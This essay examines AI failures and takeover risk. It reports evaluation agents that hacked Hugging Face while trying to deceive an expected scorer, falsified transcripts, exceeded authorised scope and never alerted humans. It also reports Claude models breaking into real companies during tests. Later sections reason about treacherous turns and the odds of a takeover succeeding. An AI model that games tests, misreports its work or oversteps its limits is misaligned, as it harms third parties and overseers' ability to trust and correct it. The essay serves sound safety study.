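Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and they could have got a perfect score by submitting them. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. Although OpenAI wasn't running such a check, the agents began looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

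OpenAI describes the agents as looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. The investigators used an AI system to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely. The motives also overlap, because an agent might have wanted another agent's records to find out how the scorer had treated them.

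An agent that already understood the scoring would have had no reason to study it. Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure that the check exists and would reject the flag it calculated. If it submits the flag without studying the scorer, it expects a 10 percent chance of success. If it thinks studying the scorer first would give it a 30 percent chance of getting past a real check, its overall chance rises to 37 percent. An agent that knew there was no check would submit the flag and pass.

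So an agent with a perfect world model would still have cheated, but it would have done so quietly. The only damage would have been to OpenAI's measurement of its models. The false belief didn't cause the gaming, but it helped turn it into an attack on an outside company. (If OpenAI had been running the check, a perfectly informed agent might have needed a more elaborate way to cheat, and that could have harmed outsiders too.)

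Some agents also thought that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the target programs. One important coordinator considered this unlikely for the targets but sent other agents to check anyway, and seems to have dropped the idea when they found no connection. It didn't need much confidence to justify checking, because it had a large budget and the search took few resources.

The agents also experimented to improve their knowledge. Some left behind small programs to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended. This was a collective version of how Cohen and colleagues' agent tests what produces its reward. Another agent planned a more ambitious experiment and then dropped it. It was more than 90 percent confident that the flag it had calculated was correct. It thought that tampering with the scoring would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases and might ruin its result in more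 than 20 percent. These rough guesses were enough for it to choose between the plans.

### What the agents knew about the rules

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI had not known it was hacking. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. At least one agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. None of the agents in the transcripts tried to alert a human.

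Their willingness to break the rules probably came from training. OpenAI found that during one of its training runs, the research model had increasingly probed its surroundings for unintended tools and had sometimes earned reward for doing so. In one case, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a site that offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the underlying computer and changed the time there, which earned it a reward. METR gave a similar explanation for o3's cheating.

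After the attack, OpenAI tested how often its models would break into systems outside their task under different conditions. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its commercial products could cut the rate by more than 99%. So the agents' inclination seems to have mattered as well as their ability, although the product software may also have limited what they could do.

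The agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. The intrusion doesn't seem to have achieved its purpose. By 13 July, where Wijk and colleagues' investigation ends, the agents had not found a general way to deceive the scorer. Many had stopped running early on 12 July, possibly because something outside their control shut them down.

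Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible only on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises how many signs the company had missed. In May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In late June, staff investigated an alert and found similar activity, but decided that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents used a shared service so heavily that it became unavailable. OpenAI closed the security holes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the agents set up their new message board.

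### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a Claude model broke into the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected in total.

In each run, the model had to find a flag hidden on another machine. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where to look. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, the machines were connected to the internet. The models initially took the real systems they found for part of the exercise, but they behaved differently once there was evidence against this:

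- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where it ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
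- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the target was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and it stopped.

Early on, Mythos wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections and partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The internet, the organisations and the year were all real. When automatic scanners began to install the package, Mythos took them for part of the simulation too. It didn't reconsider afterwards, because it could interpret any event as staged by the designers.

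Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. This fairly describes how the break-ins began, but it fits Opus 4.7's later behaviour less well. Anthropic says Opus carried on because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but reports this reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic also concedes that the lengths Mythos went to to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed. For example, Mythos tried several ways to get money for the phone number it needed to open an account.

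Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting its review, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

### Gaming, mistakes and faulty tasks

Not all of these incidents were specification gaming. The GPT-4o update clearly was, because agreeable replies won approval without helping people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to game their test by passing tasks they hadn't done, although the impossible tasks strongly encouraged this. Anthropic's models were mostly trying to do a badly set-up task, and breaking into a real company did not satisfy even its literal objective, because the flag wasn't there.

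| Case | Kind of failure | Likely effect of accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Specification gaming | None, or more effective flattery |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Attempted gaming, made worse by a false belief and impossible tasks | Quiet cheating without the attack |
| Opus 4.7 | Mistake in a faulty task, then disregard for evidence that the target was real | No attack if it had known that the flag was elsewhere |
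| Mythos 5 | Mistake in a faulty task, which it failed to correct | Probably no attack |
| Internal research model | Mistake in a faulty task, which it corrected late | Probably no attack |

The Opus 4.7 incident shows that it matters which mistaken belief is corrected. Learning that the company was real didn't stop the model, presumably because it still believed the attack might lead to the flag. If it had known where the flag was, it would have had no reason to attack the company, whether or not it cared about the harm.

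The break-ins at outside organisations therefore look largely like model exploitation. An agent with the same objective but accurate beliefs would have seen no point in them. The agents were wrong about why the attacks would help, but they knew enough about computer security to do damage.

This doesn't mean better knowledge generally makes such agents safer. These attacks were useless because what the agents were looking for wasn't in the systems they broke into. If a passing score had depended on a file at Hugging Face, agents with better knowledge would have reached it sooner.

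### Beliefs and rates

The figures can't establish how often models would behave like this. Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500 of those it checked, but many of the others may never have come across a real organisation. A useful rate would compare the number of attacks with the number of runs in which a model had the chance to make one, including those in which it turned back, but Anthropic did not report the latter number. The reported incidents may also be unrepresentative, because companies can only report those that they or their victims find.

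There is also no proper comparison group. Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped once it recognised a real target, but it draws no firm conclusion because the three models faced different scenarios. Researchers could test how much the false belief mattered by rerunning each scenario in a sealed copy, telling the model in some runs that the targets were real and in others that they were simulated. The GPT-4o update did have a comparison group, the users who kept the old version during the trial, but the trial mainly measured whether people liked the replies.

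A model's written reasoning may also differ from what it believes. Mythos gave weak reasons for concluding that it was in a simulation, and that conclusion allowed it to continue the task. It may have been honestly mistaken, or it may have produced an excuse for something it was going to do anyway. An honestly mistaken agent should stop when it gets convincing evidence that the system is real, while one that was making excuses might find another. A single transcript usually isn't enough to tell which happened.

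Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the Hugging Face transcripts while practising ways to deceive the imaginary scorer, although the investigators found only small and obvious cases. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they noticed that it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically. They also couldn't run the research model again to test their explanations, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

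None of these incidents was a catastrophe. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, Hugging Face locked the agents out, and the software registry's defences removed Mythos's package after about an hour. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, still called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot. The agents there often tried to get past automatic security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. To take control permanently, an agent would have to predict how people would respond and prevent them from stopping it, and none of these agents got far enough to show whether it could.

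## How accurate an agent must be to cause a catastrophe

Researchers can't safely test how much an agent would need to know to seize permanent control, so they argue indirectly from what competence requires, how far anyone can predict the world, and how people respond to failures. Some think a poor world model would make catastrophe unlikely. Others think any agent capable enough to be dangerous would have a good one, or that many agents with poor models could together cause a catastrophe.

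### What competence reveals

An agent that can finish many kinds of long task must have learned a good deal about its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) made this idea precise in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent accepts goals made of sub-goals to achieve in order. A goal's depth is its number of sub-goals. They assume that for every goal up to some depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time, this one succeeds at least 72 percent of the time.

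The proof recovers a world model from the agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever turns on a light 30 percent of the time, and the agent will pull it 100 times. Its first action commits it to the goal of either getting the light at most *r* times or getting it more than *r* times. A competent agent aims for more than *r* when *r* is 10 and for at most *r* when *r* is 50, and it switches near 30. Someone who offers it the choice for every value of *r* can therefore estimate how often the lever works without looking inside the agent.

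The same method works for any transition in the environment. If its true probability is *P*, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

| True probability | δ | Depth of goals | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.007 |

Making the goals ten times deeper cuts the largest possible error in the agent's model to about a third. Even an agent that maintains only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals 501 steps deep must have a fairly accurate model.

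The guarantee is weaker for rare events. At a depth of 51, the possible error for an event with a 1 percent chance is twice the chance itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. With δ at 0.1 and a depth of 501, the agent might still treat anything rarer than about one in 226 as impossible. The goals would have to be nearly nine million steps deep to guarantee that the agent knew the probability of a one-in-a-million event to within half its true value. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents that are suboptimal or plan only a limited number of steps ahead need to model only the more common transitions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise does not require a world model to capture every aspect of the environment.

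Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a small simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank as depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The result depends on the agent being good at many different goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) covers an agent that is optimal for only one reward function. If every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, the agent's policy provides exactly *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With 1,000 states and four actions, the policy provides 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, while the environment has four million transition probabilities.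 An agent with a single bad objective may know much more, but its success at that objective doesn't prove that it does.

What an agent must know also depends on what its goals refer to. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of the world, but the goals in this version still refer to the real state. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. Many proxies refer only to observations. For example, the goal of Cohen and colleagues' agent is for the camera to record a high number, so the agent could remain ignorant of anything that never affects the camera.

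### Where the theorem stops short of catastrophe

Richens and colleagues prove a separate result about myopic agents, which pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is best. The over-agreeable ChatGPT fits this description, since it could win approval without planning ahead. But an agent that seized power to serve a distant goal would not be myopic.

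A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes every state of the environment can eventually be reached from every other, which means nothing is irreversible. A catastrophe is irreversible by definition, so the theorem, taken literally, does not cover any world in which one could happen. It might still apply to the many tasks where an agent can try again, such as writing software or running a business.

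The theorem therefore makes it implausible that an agent could handle long and varied tasks well while knowing little about how the world works. That weakens the hope that dangerous agents will be badly informed. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will be accurate about rare events. An agent that is excellent at programming, negotiation and engineering could still be wrong about something as rare as a government's response to the first serious attempt by an AI to take over.

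Richens and colleagues also use the theorem to argue that powerful AI will be hard to build, because training an agent to succeed at a wide range of real tasks must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where nobody can learn such a model, an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at long tasks. How much this protects against a catastrophe depends on how much of the world nobody can model accurately.

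### Planning in an unpredictable world

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that some important things are unpredictable for any intelligence. It relies on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. After about ten days, the best weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. Better measurements help only a little, because the remaining errors keep growing at the same rate.

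AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates that each time the ball hits one of the table's round disks, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict three or four bounces. Aiming a million times more precisely, to roughly the width of an atom, adds only eight or nine more bounces.

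In pinball, a hundredfold improvement in accuracy lets the agent predict fewer than three extra bounces, a much smaller gain than in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, where a hundredfold improvement made the safe horizon about ten times longer. But the two results measure different things. The safe horizon depends on whether the agent has the right probabilities, and an agent can have the right probabilities for a pinball table without knowing where the ball will go. Chaos of this sort makes some plans unreliable without making the agent mistaken, and a well-informed agent would know which plans those are and avoid them.

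In more complicated systems, even the probabilities may change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, especially to control them precisely for a long time. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, but it is an open question whether the brain as a whole does. Heninger and Johnson also accept that AI could greatly outperform people at many tasks.

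In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system that nobody can model mathematically well enough to reproduce it in a machine. They are disputing whether the agent could exist, rather than how accurate it would be. Their argument rules out a dangerous machine only if such a machine would have to reproduce human intelligence, rather than reach similar results in some other way.

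People can't predict the weather, the economy or each other very well, but they still build companies and win wars. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes this its main reply to arguments from chaos, because if unpredictability ruled out effective planning, it would rule it out for humans too. A defender of those arguments could answer that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, but that is a strong claim and would imply that human science is nearly finished.

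People cope with unpredictability largely by correcting course. A pinball player who could nudge the ball back into line after every bounce would only have to predict one bounce at a time, which takes no special precision, instead of aiming to within an atom. People can sometimes also make a system more predictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, which normally swings chaotically but stays upright if someone vibrates it fast enough.

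An agent with poor predictions can also cope by choosing plans that tolerate mistakes. A plan that needs ten independent steps to go right, each with a 70 percent chance, works less than 3 percent of the time. If a plan needs only one of ten independent attempts to succeed, it works 97 percent of the time, even when each attempt has only a 30 percent chance. Such plans are harder to find if the attempts all rest on the same false belief, or if the first failure alerts everyone.

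In a contest, how much accuracy is enough also depends on the opponent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests that the world's uncertainties might overwhelm even an advanced AI's planning once its schemes became slightly more complicated than today's. But she adds that in competitive tasks, a small advantage over an opponent can matter a lot, however far both are from perfection. People defending themselves against an AI would have to predict the same chaotic world. AI Impacts notes that if people are already close to the limit on many skills, perhaps with the help of narrower AI tools, they might not be at much of a disadvantage.

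The argument from unpredictability works well against stories in which an AI correctly predicts a long chain of individual human reactions, but less well against cruder plans that an agent can adjust as it goes. However, a reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* observed that anyone steering a chaotic system has to keep intervening, because the system drifts off course once they lose contact with it. An agent that keeps intervening gives people more chances to notice it.

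### The treacherous turn and the sordid stumble

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how people might not notice an AI's bad goals until too late. The AI behaves well while it is weak because it understands that people would otherwise correct it or shut it down, then stops cooperating once it is strong enough to win. He called this the treacherous turn. Goertzel (2015), in an article whose main title is also *Superintelligence*, discusses the opposite possibility, a "sordid stumble", in which the AI reveals its bad values through clumsy misbehaviour before it can hide them.

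A treacherous turn requires much more knowledge than a stumble. To carry one out, an AI must know what its overseers approve of, when they are watching, and when they can no longer stop it. A mistake about any of these could expose it. A stumble requires only a bad objective and the ability to act on it. Since capabilities tend to arrive gradually, stumbles seem likely to come first. How reassuring this is depends on how long AIs can stumble before they can carry out a treacherous turn, and on how obvious their misbehaviour is.

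An AI could also skip the clumsy stage without hiding anything. Suppose its goal is to produce as many smiles as possible. Until it is far more capable than people, it may see no practical way to get smiles except by making people happy. It helps them sincerely because it hasn't thought of the harmful plan, and years of good behaviour might persuade them to trust it.

*My AGI Threat Model* describes a similar failure in an agent whose world model keeps changing after deployment. After seven years of being scrupulously helpful, the agent reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything is conscious, and no longer values human lives above those of ants. Its values referred to concepts in its old world model, and they led it to different judgments when it applied them to the new one. A more sophisticated world model causes the failure, and tests of the earlier agent would have found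 nothing wrong.

### When a failure leads to correction

Even an obvious failure is useful only if people respond well to it. They have to notice it, recognise that the objective caused it, find a change that removes the cause, and make that change before another attempt succeeds. In the incidents of 2025 and 2026, the responses failed at different steps. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days but kept testing after the early signs of the Hugging Face attack, and the first of the break-ins by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for months.

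*My AGI Threat Model* adds that developers might be able to reproduce an AI's misbehavior at will and still not know how to fix it. Some fixes could make matters worse. If trainers punish an AI for every lie they catch, the training data looks the same as if they were punishing it for getting caught, so the AI might stop lying or learn to lie more carefully. In the second case, the response to an early failure would have helped prepare the AI for a treacherous turn.

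A simple calculation shows how much depends on the response. Suppose an agent keeps trying to take control until it succeeds or until people correct it. Each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and each failure leads to an effective correction with probability *d*. The chance that the agent eventually succeeds is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

| Chance that a failure leads to correction | Eventual success at 5% per attempt | Eventual success at 90% per attempt |
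|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 90% |
| 50% | 10% | 95% |
| 10% | 34% | 99% |
| 1% | 84% | 99.9% |

If people notice half of all failures, correctly diagnose half of those, and find a working fix for 40 percent of the ones they diagnose, *d* is 10 percent. An agent with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt would then eventually succeed about a third of the time.

Accuracy matters most in determining which of the last two columns applies. An agent that can judge its own prospects waits until it has a 90 percent chance of success, and by then it hardly matters how well people learn from failures. An agent that badly overestimates itself tries when its chance is only 5 percent, and usually fails. This is the strongest reason to think that an imperfect world model protects people. If many systems exist, the overconfident ones will tend to act first, and people may see several failures before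 any serious attempt.

The calculation assumes that failed attempts leave people able to respond. In the two-plan example, even a failed attempt broke things, and a failed attempt to seize control could do damage on a much larger scale. The calculation also treats the developers as one group. *My AGI Threat Model* predicts that more and more groups will be able to train dangerous systems. One group may learn from its mistake while another repeats it, because it never heard about the mistake or is in a hurry. Even an accurate agent would sometimes give a warning, because it might have to act before its developers replaced it.

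### Knowing what people meant

An agent that can predict how people will respond to a takeover would presumably also know that they don't want one. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, based an objection on this in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He criticizes a story in which people ask a superintelligent AI to make them happy, and it puts them all on a drip of a pleasure-inducing chemical. According to Loosemore, the machine in this story understands the world brilliantly but acts on a reading of its instructions that it can see is absurd. He argues that a machine that reasoned so badly would not be clever enough to be dangerous.

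Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, had replied to this kind of objection in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013), arguing that an AI can fully understand what its designers meant and still act on the objective they gave it. The AI isn't trying to follow their instructions, so its behavior doesn't come from misreading them.

Whether better knowledge helps people therefore depends on what the AI is trying to do. Suppose someone asks an assistant to deal with an overflowing inbox. If its goal is to do what the owner meant, learning more about the owner helps it decide which messages to answer and which to file. But an assistant trying to minimise the number of unread messages could learn that it can delete them all, and perhaps that it should do so while the owner is asleep and can't stop it.

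Bensinger's reply is right about an AI with a fixed, written objective. It shows that an AI could know what people want without caring about it, but not how likely this is. Modern language models don't have a fixed, written objective. Developers train them on examples of people's instructions and on ratings of the results, so what the user meant has some influence on what the training rewards. Some people argue that this has already undermined the older fears, because today's models usually do what people want as well as understand it. The usual reply is that nobody doubted that an AI would come to understand people, and that getting it to care was always the hard part. That reply doesn't fully address the argument, which is also about what the models do.

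The experiments support part of each position. On METR's graphics-chip task, o3 cheated even though it recognised that the user didn't want this. But clear instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems. In these systems, knowledge of what people meant affects behaviour strongly in some situations and weakly in others.

What this implies for more capable systems depends on how they will choose their actions. A future programming agent might search for the actions most likely to get the software written, find that taking over the world is one of them, and avoid it only if something else stops it. Or training might shape the agent to work like a conscientious programmer and never evaluate such plans. More knowledge would make the first kind of agent more dangerous, but not the second. Nobody knows which is closer to what training will produce, and the answer may differ between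 developers.

### How close is close enough

An AI's values might also differ slightly from people's without causing a disaster. Grace points out that people's values differ from one another too, and that most people live together well enough. So someone who predicts catastrophe has to show that training will leave a difference large enough to cause one, not just that training will be imperfect. Nobody knows how large that difference would have to be.

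She compares values with faces. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, which ruins the picture, but a network trained on photographs almost never does. Similarly, people who try to write down human values may forget something essential, such as the wish not to be bored, while a network that learns values from many examples might get everything roughly right.

Grace's comparison to faces may be misleading, though, because a network that draws typical faces only has to be accurate about those. An agent that searches for the situation its learned values rate most highly may reach one unlike any of the examples it learned from, where the errors can be much larger. The learned Doom simulator failed in this way when an agent looked for its weaknesses. The comparison is more apt if the agent mostly does ordinary things and doesn't search very hard.

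She also questions whether many goals would make a takeover worthwhile. A player who wants to win a timed game of chess has no reason to spend the time accumulating resources. Most people could use control of the universe, but they rarely try to get it because it would be enormously difficult and hardly any of their goals need it. Taking control may be easier for an AI, but the argument for catastrophe needs it to be so much easier that it becomes the best plan. The less an agent knows about how to take control, the harder the attempt is and the better the ordinary ways of reaching its goal look. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no good reason to call it overwhelmingly likely.

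### Many systems and no planner

All of this assumes that catastrophe would come from an agent that sets out to take control. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described another route in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure. It can reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime, and raise the satisfaction people report more easily than it can help them live well. In his scenario, as AI systems run more of society, the measures keep improving while people gradually lose the ability to understand and change what is happening.

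Several AI systems can cause harm together even if each has very limited knowledge. Suppose a national health service uses one system to manage its waiting lists, another to handle complaints, and a third to write reports for the minister. The first learns that waiting lists get shorter when joining them takes more paperwork. The second learns that a quick, sympathetic reply closes most complaints. The third learns that ministers give high marks to clear, reassuring reports. None of these systems has a model of the whole health service, and each could have learned its tactic by trial and error. But together they make care harder to get and hide the evidence from the minister, who could do something about it.

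If this is how things go wrong, errors in the systems' world models offer much less protection. No system attempts a takeover, so none has to predict how people would respond to one. No single failure looks like an obvious mistake, either. The slow pace gives people more time to respond but makes it harder to tell when they should.

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in 2019 that the scenario is an extreme form of a familiar problem, in which owners rely on managers, and patients on doctors, who know more than they do and have their own interests. He argued that economists' work on such relationships gives no general reason to expect much greater losses when the agents become more intelligent. However, that work mostly concerns human agents, whom other humans can replace. Taking a job back from a system would be harder than taking it back from a manager if no living person knew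 how to do without the system.

Grace makes a related point about corporations, which pursue goals that differ from society's and can do far more than any individual. The basic argument for AI risk would seem to imply that corporations will destroy the world. In practice they cause real problems that governments and other organisations have mostly contained. If the reply is that corporations consist of people, or that they aren't intelligent or consistent enough to be so dangerous, then, as Grace says, the argument about AI has to include those differences and show that they matter. The most important difference for Christiano's story is probably the human staff, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or simply notice that something is wrong. Replacing them with systems that each follow a measure would remove that check.

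She gives other reasons to expect people to keep more control than such stories suggest. The income from an AI system's work goes to its owners, not the system. People can use AI tools themselves, so the gap between AI agents and people with good tools may stay small. They also have reason to avoid systems they can't trust, even capable ones. If the gap is small, people would lose control slowly, and governments could counter the trend by subsidising human involvement or putting AI systems at a disadvantage. These reasons are less convincing if companies that hand more decisions to AI outcompete those that don't.

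Whether people can correct a badly specified goal depends largely on whether they keep some source of information that the systems don't influence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot produced value when someone replaced its proxy often enough, based on the real state of the world. In the health service, an independent survey of patients would expose the missing care, and the minister could then change what the systems are rewarded for. If the survey were run by a system rewarded for high response rates or satisfied clients, the minister might never make that correction. OpenAI had a small version of this problem when it judged its sycophantic update by the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped make the update sycophantic.

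Even a badly run health service is not a catastrophe in the sense of permanent human disempowerment. For that, people would have to lose control of most of what they depend on and be unable to take it back. This might happen if nobody could run the power supply or grow enough food without the AI systems, or if the systems had come to shape the elections and courts through which people would change course. Christiano's story explains how a society could drift in that direction without any agent planning it. How far it would drift before enough people objected depends on human institutions, and we could not work that out from a more accurate account of what the AI systems know.
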